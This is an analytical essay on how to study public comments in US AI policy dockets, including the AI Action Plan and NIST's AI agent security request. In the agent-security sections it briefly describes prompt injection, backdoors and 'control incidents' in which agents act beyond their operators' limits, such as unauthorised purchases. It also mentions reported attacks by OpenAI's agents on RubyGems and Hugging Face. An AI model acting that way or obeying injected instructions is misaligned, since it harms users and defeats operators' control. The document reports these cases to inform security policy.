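Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and analysed 2,664. A two-page minimum removed 10,452 comments (76% of the total). Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of those. The researchers had no information on who wrote the other 2,125, nearly all of which were brief form letters. Later steps to deal with unreadable files, extra attachments and duplicates removed another 582.

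The two-page rule probably does little harm to a study of citations, because one-paragraph comments rarely cite anything, but it would badly distort a study of what the public wants. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a think tank's analysis of the Action Plan file, counted 9,313 responses from individuals. More than 90% of these were extremely short, and around 95% concerned AI and copyright. That is about 8,800 comments, or 88% of the whole file. IFP also extracted 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions by organisations that it thought most likely to contain policy ideas. The most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. A length rule would therefore remove most of the copyright comments and leave a file spread across many topics.

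Filtering for quality is riskier than filtering for length. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard working paper on the same file, used a language model to discard 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One commenter wanted data centres in Utah, and another called AI a "huckster scam" that had no place in America's future. Neither gave much detail, but both took a side on AI policy. If people who dislike AI tend to write more bluntly, this filter will make the public look friendlier to AI than it is. Reporting the results with and without the discarded comments would show whether the filter changed them.

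Researchers also have to decide what counts as a duplicate. Tran and colleagues compared every pair of comments within a docket using a measure called Indel similarity:

similarity = 1 − (characters deleted + characters inserted) ÷ (combined length of the two texts).

Pairs that scored above 0.90 counted as near-duplicates. Suppose two people each send a 1,000-character letter from the same template, but the second replaces 60 characters with 60 different ones. Turning one letter into the other takes 60 deletions and 60 insertions, so the similarity is 1 − 120 ÷ 2,000 = 0.94 and the software flags the pair. If the second person replaces 150 characters, the score falls to 0.85 and both letters are kept.

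Tran and colleagues found two nearly identical letters, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from the owner of a small business, objecting to OpenAI and Google seeking exceptions from copyright law. The writers could easily be two real people who agree. Deleting one letter makes sense when counting arguments but undercounts supporters, so it is better to keep one copy and record how many letters there were.

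### Fake comments and organised ones

The worst known case of fake comments in a US docket concerned internet regulation, not AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general investigated and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

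A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments for repeal. The campaign had paid contractors to recruit supporters, but they instead submitted comments in people's names without their consent. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old college student used software to send about 7.7 million comments under invented names in support of the rules.

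A few contractors and one student produced most of the comments in that docket, so it was not a reliable measure of public opinion. Checking only the industry's comments would have missed slightly more than half of the fakes. The FCC repealed the rules, but it had proposed to do so before it asked for comments, so the repeal does not show that the fake comments influenced the decision.

Organised comments can be genuine even when they look alike, as when a union's members read a template, agree with it and sign it. Software can also vary the wording of fake comments, so similarity is a poor test of whether comments are fake. A better test is to contact a sample of the supposed authors and ask whether they sent anything.

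Language models make wording an even less reliable guide. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written policy feedback, found that models already perform well on style and argument. It warns that better style and framing could help more comments get past filters. A two-page minimum does not prevent this, because models can easily write two pages.

### Deciding who is speaking

After discarding the 485 responses, Carvão and colleagues sorted the remaining Action Plan comments into 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society. The Civil Society group includes individuals, all trade associations, and large companies outside the technology industry, so it contains the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and JPMorgan Chase as well as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

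If IFP's count is about right, individuals sent roughly 95% of the Civil Society comments, and most of them wrote about copyright. The paper's charts of civil society opinion therefore mainly reflect the views of individuals. Its more detailed account of what advocacy groups, universities and think tanks want comes from a close reading of 11 submissions.

Tran and colleagues use six types instead: individuals, businesses, trade associations and coalitions, civil society organisations, universities, and governments. This scheme is better for studying industry influence because it separates companies from the associations that speak for them, and both from the public, but it still depends on accurate labels. The researchers had an AI tool look up each organisation and assign it an official industry code, and the tool was right 84% of the time on a test set of 100. They kept only its more confident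 answers.

*Lost in Translation* (2025) compared AI consultations in three countries and found that the mix of commenters varied with outreach, the design of the consultation and local concerns about AI. Individuals sent 36% of the Australian responses, compared with about 93% of those on the US Action Plan. Commenters choose to take part, so these shares are weak evidence about the wider population and don't show that Americans care more about AI than Australians do.

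### Coding positions with a language model

Ten thousand comments are too many for most teams to read, so Carvão and colleagues had a model give each comment two labels from a list of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI, and national security hawk. In a trial, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed on the type of institution about 99% of the time and on worldviews about 85%. The team refined the instructions and used Gemini for the full set of comments because it was much cheaper.

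Some of the 85% agreement between two models would occur by chance, as with raw agreement between two people. The models may also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text. Only a comparison with human coders can reveal these shared mistakes, and for the full file Carvão and colleagues report correcting just a few errors by hand.

The label definitions also overlap, which makes frames harder to study. The instructions list "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but they tell the model to label arguments about American leadership in global competition as "national security hawk". A letter warning that regulation will let China take the lead fits both labels. An analyst counting uses of the race frame would have to combine the two, and would then also count complaints about red tape and proposals for military cloud computing.

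Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, describe a system that is easier to check because it must support every label with an exact quotation from the comment. They ran it on 4,322 submissions about the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act and obtained 15,368 topic labels backed by 20,951 quotations. Because the system could add topics to the original list, it found complaints that a fixed list would have missed, about age verification and about payment companies censoring content.

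A quotation can still be taken out of context, but a reader can check it against the original comment. For a docket on AI agents, a model could propose frames and quotations for every comment while two people independently code a random sample. The analyst would then calculate kappa between the two people, and between each person and the model.

### Businesses that want different rules

Even accurate labels can mislead if the analyst treats business as a single interest. An earlier study, *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), used multiple-choice answers instead of coding text. The answers came from the European Commission's 2020 consultation, held a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Of the 1,216 contributions, the study excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU, which left 505.

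Respondents rated six concerns about AI, such as safety and discrimination, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They also rated six possible mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. These are the average scores that the researchers' statistical model predicts for each group:

| Respondent | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
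| --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted laxer rules, but on average they still rated binding requirements as important. Coding responses only as "for regulation" or "against regulation" would lose one of those facts. The scores are also less precise than they look, because two respondents can both call human oversight "very important" and have quite different rules in mind. Many non-business respondents scored so close to 5 that the scale barely distinguished between them.

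Only 52 of the 201 businesses were technology companies, so the business average mostly describes other firms. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Companies there may have wanted looser rules because they had more to gain from an open market, though the gap would also be wider if NGOs there were more worried.

The Action Plan letters that Carvão and colleagues read closely show that companies disagreed with each other. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, called assessments of an algorithm's effects a "gut punch to startups", while IBM encouraged voluntary ones. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests for developers if there was evidence that their systems posed critical national security risks. It also asked for export restrictions on certain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Meta opposed such restrictions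 on openly released weights, arguing that they would weaken the United States.

Carvão is a former IBM executive and a venture capital investor, so the paper's description of IBM as a responsible AI advocate is worth checking. Its quotations still show that companies differed on most of these issues, so the claim that "the industry got what it wanted" is too vague. The companies were much closer on preemption. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors all asked for federal law to override state AI laws, so if that happens, it will be harder to credit any one of them.

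### Which commenters supply the evidence

The law professor Wendy Wagner describes information capture as gaining control of a regulator's decision through the volume or complexity of the information supplied. If AI companies were doing this through public comments, their comments should contain more technical evidence than anyone else's. Tran and colleagues tested this by counting the sources commenters cited.

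They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the citations and checked its work against 101 documents that they had annotated by hand. About 82% of the citing sentences it extracted were correct, and it found about 90% of those present. The researchers then fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts. It estimates how many sources each type of commenter cites at a given length, while allowing for the habits of particular organisations and the differences between dockets. Leaving those two adjustments aside, the model is

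expected sources = 4.0 × ratio for commenter type × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26.

Businesses are the baseline, with a ratio of 1, and a business comment of typical length is expected to cite about four sources. The ratio for universities is 2.40, so a university comment of the same length is expected to cite between nine and ten. Doubling a comment's length has about the same effect, multiplying the expected number of sources by 2^1.26, or 2.4.

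The table gives the ratios for all sources and for three kinds of source. An asterisk marks a figure that is not statistically distinguishable from the figure for businesses.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
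| Governments | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

In comments of equal length, every other kind of organisation cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research about eight times as often. Businesses mainly cited websites. These findings count against the simplest version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with studies that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues point out that they are also hard to reconcile with companies' calls for evidence-based policy.

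The comparison is incomplete, though. It holds length constant, so it measures how densely a comment cites sources, but an overworked official has to deal with the total amount of material. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, and could still have supplied much of that material. Companies may also leave citations to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. And an agency can struggle with a long engineering argument or a company's internal test results even if the comment cites nothing.

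Tran and colleagues also measured how often commenters cite their own organisation's work. Of the 779 commenters in this analysis, 55.8% did so at least once, but 38 made 54.8% of all self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

Among research articles alone, 40% of the works that universities cited came from their own institution, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's discussion section that business commenters most often refer to their own research. Businesses do stand out in that 64% of their research self-citations were to preprints. A paper counts as a self-citation if any of its authors belongs to the commenter's organisation, so a university with thousands of researchers will often cite itself without trying to promote anything.

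The researchers also call civil society organisations "honest brokers", who widen the choices before officials, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow them. Citation counts can't establish this, because a group could cite 30 sources that all favour the same remedy, and the researchers did not record which remedies the comments supported.

The study also cannot show influence, because it measures what commenters sent but not what agencies did with it. This is partly because many of these requests have not led to any regulation. A company could also cite very little in public and persuade officials in a private meeting, so finding no sign of capture in the comments would not rule out industry capture by other means.

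### Comparing the comments with the AI Action Plan

The comments can be compared with the Action Plan, although the plan is advisory and not legally binding. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together, and counted word frequencies. They found that individuals were mainly worried about AI's impact on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. In their comparison, the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development, and gives less attention to those of individuals.

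IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations and found a less consistent match. The plan adopted common requests for AI education, data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business. It left out three of the organisations' most common priorities: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses. It also gave top priority to opposing "woke AI", which only a few of the organisations had emphasised.

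The two findings are compatible because documents can share a topic without agreeing. A topic model can detect that a company's letter and the plan both discuss security, but not whether they recommend the same policy. Its results may also reflect style, since a government plan and a corporate letter share a policy vocabulary that an illustrator's complaint about stolen drawings lacks. Leaving copyright out of the plan would by itself make individuals look ignored, since nearly all of them wrote about it. President Trump did address copyright in his speech announcing the plan, saying that enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation, but a comparison of the texts alone would miss that position.

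IAPP's analysis catches such differences because people read the comments. But it does not report how many comments raised each theme or how its staff decided that a theme was significant, so another team could not repeat it and expect the same list.

### Which came first

The dates create a bigger problem for any claim that the comments shaped the plan:

- January 20, 2025: President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI.
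- January 23: A new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", called for an action plan.
- February 6: The government published its request for comments.
- March 15: The comment period closed.
- July 23: The White House released the plan.

Before any comments arrived, the government had already framed AI policy in terms of red tape and the global race, as companies would in their answers. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) said the plan would ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation", and that the revoked order had held companies back by imposing such requirements. The White House's press release, *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), called the plan a first step towards "securing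 and advancing American AI dominance".

Companies may even have taken their language from the administration. They could read the request before they wrote, and they had good reason to sound agreeable. Tech Brew (2025) counted 22 uses of "freedom" in OpenAI's 15-page submission, which told the White House that the company agreed with the administration about AI bringing prosperity and freedom. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) reported that common themes in the submissions matched the administration's optimistic, pro-industry stance. If officials and companies both complain about burdensome rules, we can't tell from that similarity alone who persuaded whom.

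Companies may still have influenced the January order through campaign advisers, donations or meetings during the transition. Testing that would require evidence of what the incoming officials thought in 2024, which the docket doesn't contain because it only opened in February 2025.

A stronger test is to look for an idea that is missing from the request but appears in the comments and then in the plan. State AI laws are a good candidate, because the request listed "regulation and governance" among many possible topics but did not mention state laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta then asked for federal preemption. Under the plan, the White House budget office was to work with agencies so that they would consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, and the FCC was to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties.

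The order of events is consistent with the comments having influenced the plan, but officials could have taken the idea from a debate in Congress instead. Before the plan came out, Congress had considered and rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, which the White House had supported. The same companies may also have been lobbying in that debate. The companies received less than they had requested, because an advisory plan cannot override state law.

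The FCC's role might be easier to trace. IAPP found it surprising that the plan gave tasks to independent agencies, and an unexpected detail is more likely to have a single origin. An analyst could search all 10,068 responses for any that suggested a role for the FCC. One letter with the same legal argument would be far better evidence of influence than hundreds of letters about red tape, though the analyst would still have to check whether officials had discussed the idea earlier.

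### When the request supplies the frame

One of the plan's instructions led to another docket. In September 2025 the White House science office asked the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes five kinds of barrier:

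- rules that assume a human will do the work
- laws that cannot accommodate AI at all
- rules whose application to AI is unclear
- rules aimed directly at AI
- organisational problems, such as untrained staff

The notice also says that complete deregulation would not deliver AI's benefits, and that good policy should protect the public. But its six questions are about barriers and how to remove them, and none is about where people need more protection. A consumer group that wanted new rules for AI agents would have had to go beyond the questions to say so. The notice requests exact citations to laws and regulations, which are easier to provide for a company with lawyers than for someone whose agent made an unwanted purchase.

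If most responses to this request complain about regulation, that will partly be because the government asked for complaints. By contrast, in the EU's 2020 consultation, the French aerospace company Thales objected that the Commission had put the emphasis "more on concerns than on opportunities". Before comparing frames across dockets, analysts should therefore code each request with the same codebook they use for the comments, because a frame that commenters introduce unprompted is better evidence of their priorities than one that repeats the request's own.

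The wording of a request for comment can determine whether a safeguard for AI agents looks like a problem. The September notice lists requirements for human oversight among the assumptions that may not suit AI systems. In its later docket on agent security, NIST asked about human approval as a way to control what agents do. A company that described payment approvals as an obstacle would have been answering the September notice's question but disputing the premise of NIST's.

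## The US docket on AI agent security as a worked example

NIST opened docket NIST-2025-0035 on January 8, 2026, with a request for information about the security of AI agents, and comments closed on March 9. NIST has since summarised the replies and published related guidance, so an analyst can follow the argument from the government's first questions to what officials wrote later.

### Coding the request

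In the request, NIST framed the problem as security, writing that agents "may be susceptible to hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits". It gave three causes: attackers who feed a model harmful data, people who hide a backdoor in a model, and models that pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with them. The remedies were technical controls, tests and guidelines. NIST blamed nobody in particular, so there is hardly any moral judgement to code.

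NIST also framed adoption as desirable, warning that insecure agents could "curb adoption of the latest AI innovations" and saying that widespread adoption would advance American competitiveness. Respondents who thought agents were already spreading too fast would have had to reject that premise before answering the questions.

The request listed six existing NIST documents, including the AI Risk Management Framework, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. In question 2(e), NIST asked which frameworks were most relevant to agents, what hindered their use, and whether some existing practices might not suit agents. The easiest reply is to recommend keeping the frameworks and adding to them. NIST did not ask whether agents needed binding rules.

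The docket contained 24 lettered questions, nine of them marked as priorities for respondents with little time. The nine cover threats, controls, frameworks, testing, containment, undoing mistakes and monitoring. Question 4(c), on how agents deal with outsiders such as other agents, websites and people who aren't using the agent, was not marked as a priority.

NIST did not ask about liability, whether agents will replace workers, or whether a few companies will control the market. The word "mandatory" appears once, in a question about which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities. NIST welcomed other information only if it concerned security, and it particularly invited developers, deployers and security researchers to reply. These limits fit NIST's role, so they are not evidence that the industry wrote the questions.

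### What the filers wanted

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) wrote *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the docket, for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank whose president is Wallsten. They state that the filings are not affiliated with the institute, but they do not name its funders, so readers can't tell from the review whether any filer funds it.

The review counted more than 80 substantive comments, and its index links to 72 filings. The document numbers in the index run to 535, which suggests that the docket contains many more documents than the review covers. Companies and trade associations dominate the index. It also includes universities, think tanks and California's privacy regulator, but no recognisable trade union or consumer group.

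Four positions recur:

- Extend existing frameworks. This was the most common position, and its supporters included Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a university research centre. They wanted "overlays" or "profiles", which adapt a general framework to one kind of system.
- Keep guidance voluntary and based on risk. Eight trade associations and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for this.
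- Treat agents as identities. Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others wanted each agent to have its own credentials and limited permissions, which someone could revoke quickly.
- Scale human oversight with the stakes. Docusign's example was an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

Many filers also agreed that the main threat was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Several wanted at least one fixed control outside the model, because attackers can often get around a model's refusals.

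Some filers proposed standards close to their own business. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, suggested a domain-based naming service for agents. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wanted agents to run in virtual machines instead of containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system.

The index also suggests that NIST's priorities influenced the replies. It lists question 2(e), on frameworks, individually for 27 filings and question 4(c), on outsiders, for only 10. The entries for Hitachi and the Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade association, list exactly the nine priority questions. Many entries list only whole sections, so the true counts could be higher. Some filers may also have found the frameworks more interesting.

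### Filers who widened the question

A reader who relied on the institute's index would miss a civil society filing that asked for much more. Mallah (2026) wrote *NIST RFI Response* for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI. Mallah agreed with the companies that NIST should extend its frameworks and that oversight should vary with the risk, but also wanted developer and deployer liability for harm, mandatory incident reports above a certain scale, and minimum security requirements in federal purchasing.

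NIST had asked what would speed up the adoption of security practices, and Mallah framed these demands as an answer. Mallah wrote that "the most effective adoption driver is liability clarity", because companies protect themselves when failure exposes them to lawsuits. Mallah also predicted that better security will make the public more willing to adopt agents. A researcher who coded the filing only for its adoption frame would group Mallah with the trade associations.

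The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) rejected NIST's framing more openly, calling it "dangerously incomplete" because a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm. It cited court rulings, insurance exclusions and state laws as evidence, none of which NIST had asked about.

Besides critics' filings, the index omits a joint filing by two industry coalitions, described in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, and a response from two academic computing bodies, which Mackoul (2026) announced in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*. It also omits *Agent Security RFI*, in which a think tank warned that adoption could either stall from too much caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach.

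Two filings in the index kept closer to NIST's frame. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) presents the view of a group of leading model developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*.

The table codes seven filers as an illustration, not a sample, so it doesn't show how common each frame was. The entries for the Consumer Technology Association, ACT and Princeton rely on Wallsten and Oh Lam's summaries.

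| Filer | Type | Frame | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Model developers | Security: ordinary controls were not designed for some of the risks | Research and guidance on agents' access to tools |
| Consumer Technology Association | Trade association | Economic benefit: $450–650 billion in annual revenue by 2030 | Voluntary guidance |
| ACT, the App Association | Trade association | Burden on small firms | Voluntary guidance that doesn't assume a giant company's resources |
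| Princeton researchers | University | Reliability: critical infrastructure needs at least 99.9% | Standard methods for testing reliability |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Think tank | Security: limits on access leave some risk while an agent runs | A separate layer of oversight, and reports of near misses |
| Future of Life Institute | Civil society | Catastrophic risk and accountability | Liability, mandatory incident reports and independent assessment |
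| The Box Commons | Civil society | Harmful behaviour by secure agents | Treat behavioural safety as a field of its own |

NIST had already supplied the developers' frame but had not mentioned small firms, so ACT's frame would be easier to trace in later documents.

### The Agentic Futures Initiative

One filer, the Agentic Futures Initiative, is a lobbying group that companies launched in October 2025. *AI agents are getting a lobby group in DC* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the lobbying firm Aquia Group was organising it to educate lawmakers about agents. *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents* (Boulos, 2025) lists the companies at the launch as Anthropic, Intuit, Edgerunner AI, Unstructured, Shift5, Lilt AI and Imbue, which is Boulos's company.

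Anthropic and Intuit also filed comments in their own names, and Anthropic helped found the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic therefore had up to three ways to put its views before NIST, and an analyst who counts filings would treat these as the views of separate commenters. It is better to list each group's members and check whether the group's position differs from theirs.

The initiative's members may not all want what the largest developers want. Boulos hoped for common protocols that start-ups could use as freely as big companies, and Albergotti noted the risk that companies would build "walled gardens" to keep competitors out. Yet Wallsten and Oh Lam found that ACT was the only filer to directly raise the danger that standards would shut out small developers. If they are right, the initiative did not directly raise this concern in a docket about security, although the concern had been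 part of the case for starting the group.

### NIST's own summary

In May 2026, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5), by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues. According to the summary, commenters widely agreed that agents pose new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They saw roles for government that included providing guidance on implementation, helping with information sharing, and promoting standards.

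NIST's questions had already suggested each of these points of agreement. The agency had asked which threats were unique to agents, how far those threats created barriers to adoption, and whether existing practices might be unsuitable.

Adoption is the clearest example. In the institute's index, only nine filings individually list question 1(c), on barriers to adoption, and Wallsten and Oh Lam did not include the point among their ten main findings. NIST's summary may still be accurate, since filers could raise adoption elsewhere, as Mallah did. But two honest summaries of the same docket can differ because the people who wrote the questions tend to look for answers to them.

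In their abstract, Riggs and colleagues list only supportive roles for government. They don't mention liability or mandatory reporting, the two of Mallah's demands that would burden companies most. This may be because few filers made those demands, as would be expected in replies to questions about technical controls.

### Which demands could show industry influence

A demand could point to industry influence only if it was missing from the request and came from industry filings alone. Here is how six of the demands compare.

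| Demand | In NIST's earlier documents? | Who made it | What officials published later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extend existing frameworks | Yes, from August 2025 | Companies, trade associations, CSET, Future of Life Institute | A draft attack taxonomy focused on agents |
| Keep guidance voluntary | Yes, in January 2026 | Trade associations | Voluntary practices for handling incidents |
| Give agents their own identities | Yes, in February 2026 | Identity companies, OpenID Foundation | A blog post recommending it |
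| Match oversight to the stakes | Partly, in January 2026 | Business software companies, Future of Life Institute | A warning about too many approvals |
| Redefine "incident" for agents | No | Anthropic and Microsoft | A new definition |
| Record near misses | No | Foundation for American Innovation | A definition of a near miss |

The most common request was for control overlays for AI agents, which NIST had already said it planned to produce. NIST published a plan for AI overlays in August 2025, and the proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents (*SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*). *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025), a report on the plan from the same month, also mentions autonomous agents. If NIST finished the agent overlays, a raw preference attainment score would count this as a success for Amazon and Microsoft,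 even though their filings would have gained them nothing new.

Companies could still have influenced the plan earlier. Starting in August 2025, NIST invited outsiders to a Slack channel where they could talk to its researchers and contribute to the overlays. Records from that channel would be better evidence than the docket, because outsiders could use the channel before NIST wrote its questions about agents.

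In a November 9 bulletin, NIST (2026) announced a draft extension of its attack taxonomy that focuses on agents, with comments due by December 18. The 2025 version of the taxonomy was one of the six documents in the request.

NIST chose voluntary guidance in its January announcement, before the trade associations asked for it. It has described the overlays as optional too, telling organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. The associations were defending an existing position, and we can't tell from the docket whether NIST would have kept it without them.

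#### A shared phrase about identity

NIST's separate project on agent identity began before the docket closed. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 5, 2026) proposed ways to tell agents from people, link each agent to a user and record what it does. Companies that later asked NIST for agent identities were therefore supporting a plan already under way.

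The wording of the filings may have had some effect on NIST's. Okta's filing called for "first-class digital identities". Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo later wrote in a NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*, that organisations need to treat agents "like first-class entities" with their own credentials. "First-class" appears in neither the January request nor the February paper. Fisher and Galluzzo also say their topics came from comments on the February paper and extensive discussions with people working on agents.

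This is good evidence that outsiders helped choose the topics, but weak evidence that Okta supplied the phrase. Programmers have long used "first-class" for anything that a system treats as a full member, and the recommendation follows from the February plan.

#### Approvals and consent fatigue

Fisher and Galluzzo also warned that relying too heavily on human approval, one of the controls in NIST's request, causes "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" without reading. They compared this to attacks that flood someone with login requests until the person accepts one. As one solution, they pointed to AI companies' work on approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions.

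Companies that find approvals burdensome will welcome this argument, but the problem is real, and critics of the industry also want selective approval. The two sides disagree about which actions should need it. Mallah would require a human's permission for actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders, and notes that a settled payment can't be recalled. That rule would cover the laptop purchase, but a company that set its threshold by price might let the agent buy the laptop without asking. Mallah and the company could both describe their rules as oversight that scales with the stakes, so an analyst should code the threshold as well as the description.

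#### A new kind of incident

The definition of an incident is the most likely place to find industry influence. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the definitions in federal information security law and NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61, do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. If an agent misuses access that its operator gave it, there may be no intruder to report.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, addressed this gap. It defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The agencies contrasted this with the SP 800-61 definition, in which a system or information is the target. A control incident starts with the agent and need not involve hacking. One of the agencies' examples is an unauthorised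 financial transaction, so the unwanted laptop might count if the agent broke a spending limit. But the agencies would not treat a purchase made under an attacker's instructions mainly as a control incident.

The request did not mention this problem with the definitions. Wallsten and Oh Lam name only two companies that raised it, and the later guidance addresses it. But NIST had already written in January that models could threaten security even if no one had tampered with them. Officials could also have noticed the problem from incidents such as the attacks by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems and Hugging Face. The next step would be to compare the two filings with the agencies' text and find out when officials first discussed the change.

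Even a confirmed match would not amount to capture. The new definition might simply be good technical advice, and it does not clearly benefit AI companies, since it widens the range of events they are asked to record and report.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also proposed a standard format for reporting incidents and near misses, including attacks that an agent's controls had blocked. The October guidance defines a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Safety investigators in other industries have long studied near misses, so the agencies could have got the idea elsewhere.

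In the guidance, the agencies also ask companies to notify the government and share information with the public. Mallah had asked for mandatory reports, arguing that companies have systematic reasons not to disclose their failures. The agencies made all the practices voluntary and aimed them mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents, so a small firm selling a shopping agent would have little reason to think the practices applied to it.

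An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". Anyone repeating this comparison needs to search for the new terms as well as the old ones, because a search for "AI agent" alone could miss the October guidance and the November draft.

### Standards as a route of influence

Wallsten and Oh Lam think the market currently makes capture hard, because no part of it is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework. The filers sell models, identity systems, cloud services, monitoring tools and secure environments.

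This is a reasonable argument against the idea that a single company controls NIST's work, but it includes no market shares, and a long list of filers doesn't prove that a market is competitive. Competing companies can also want the same thing from government. The trade associations, which represent many rival firms, agreed that guidance should be voluntary. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture concerns the industry's interests, so it doesn't require a dominant firm.

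Wallsten and Oh Lam are more worried about the standards process itself. If NIST chooses one design for agent identity, every other company has to build against it, and the firm behind the design gains a lasting advantage. They warn that calling the standard voluntary may make little difference, because it could become binding in practice through three routes:

- Courts may use it as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases.
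- Federal agencies may require it from their suppliers.
- Insurers may make it a condition of cover.

Suppose the buyer of the unwanted laptop sues the agent's developer. If NIST guidance recommended approval before every purchase, the buyer could cite it as evidence that the developer was careless. If the guidance warned against too many approvals, the developer could cite it in defence. The guidance is voluntary, but one sentence in it could still affect who pays, which gives companies a reason to care about its wording.

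Wallsten and Oh Lam predict this but cite no court case, contract or insurance policy in which it has happened with agents. Mallah expects federal purchasing to work similarly but sees that as an advantage, because minimum requirements for suppliers would push the whole market to improve. The same process could raise security and exclude small firms, depending on what the standard requires and how much it costs to meet.

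A design can also gain an advantage before officials begin writing. Booth and colleagues were considering six standards, and the first they listed was the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect agents with outside tools and data. Anthropic had given the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. According to Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, "platinum" membership cost $350,000, and the founding members at that level were AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

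Filings in the docket are unlikely to explain that choice, because Booth and colleagues published their list a month before comments closed. A more likely reason is that the protocol was already in use. Anthropic gave up sole control of the protocol by donating it, but the donation may also make officials and rivals more willing to accept it as a neutral standard. Mallah's group belongs to one of the foundation's working groups, so critics are not entirely excluded. Mallah still warned NIST that the protocol lacks a mature way to verify an agent's identity.

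The other five candidates limit Anthropic's advantage. The protocol relies on OAuth and OpenID Connect, older standards for granting access and confirming identity. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, also filed comments. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes the foundation as a non-profit with nearly two decades of work on identity standards. A non-profit can also have a stake in its own standard, although it gains less from licences or sales than a company would.

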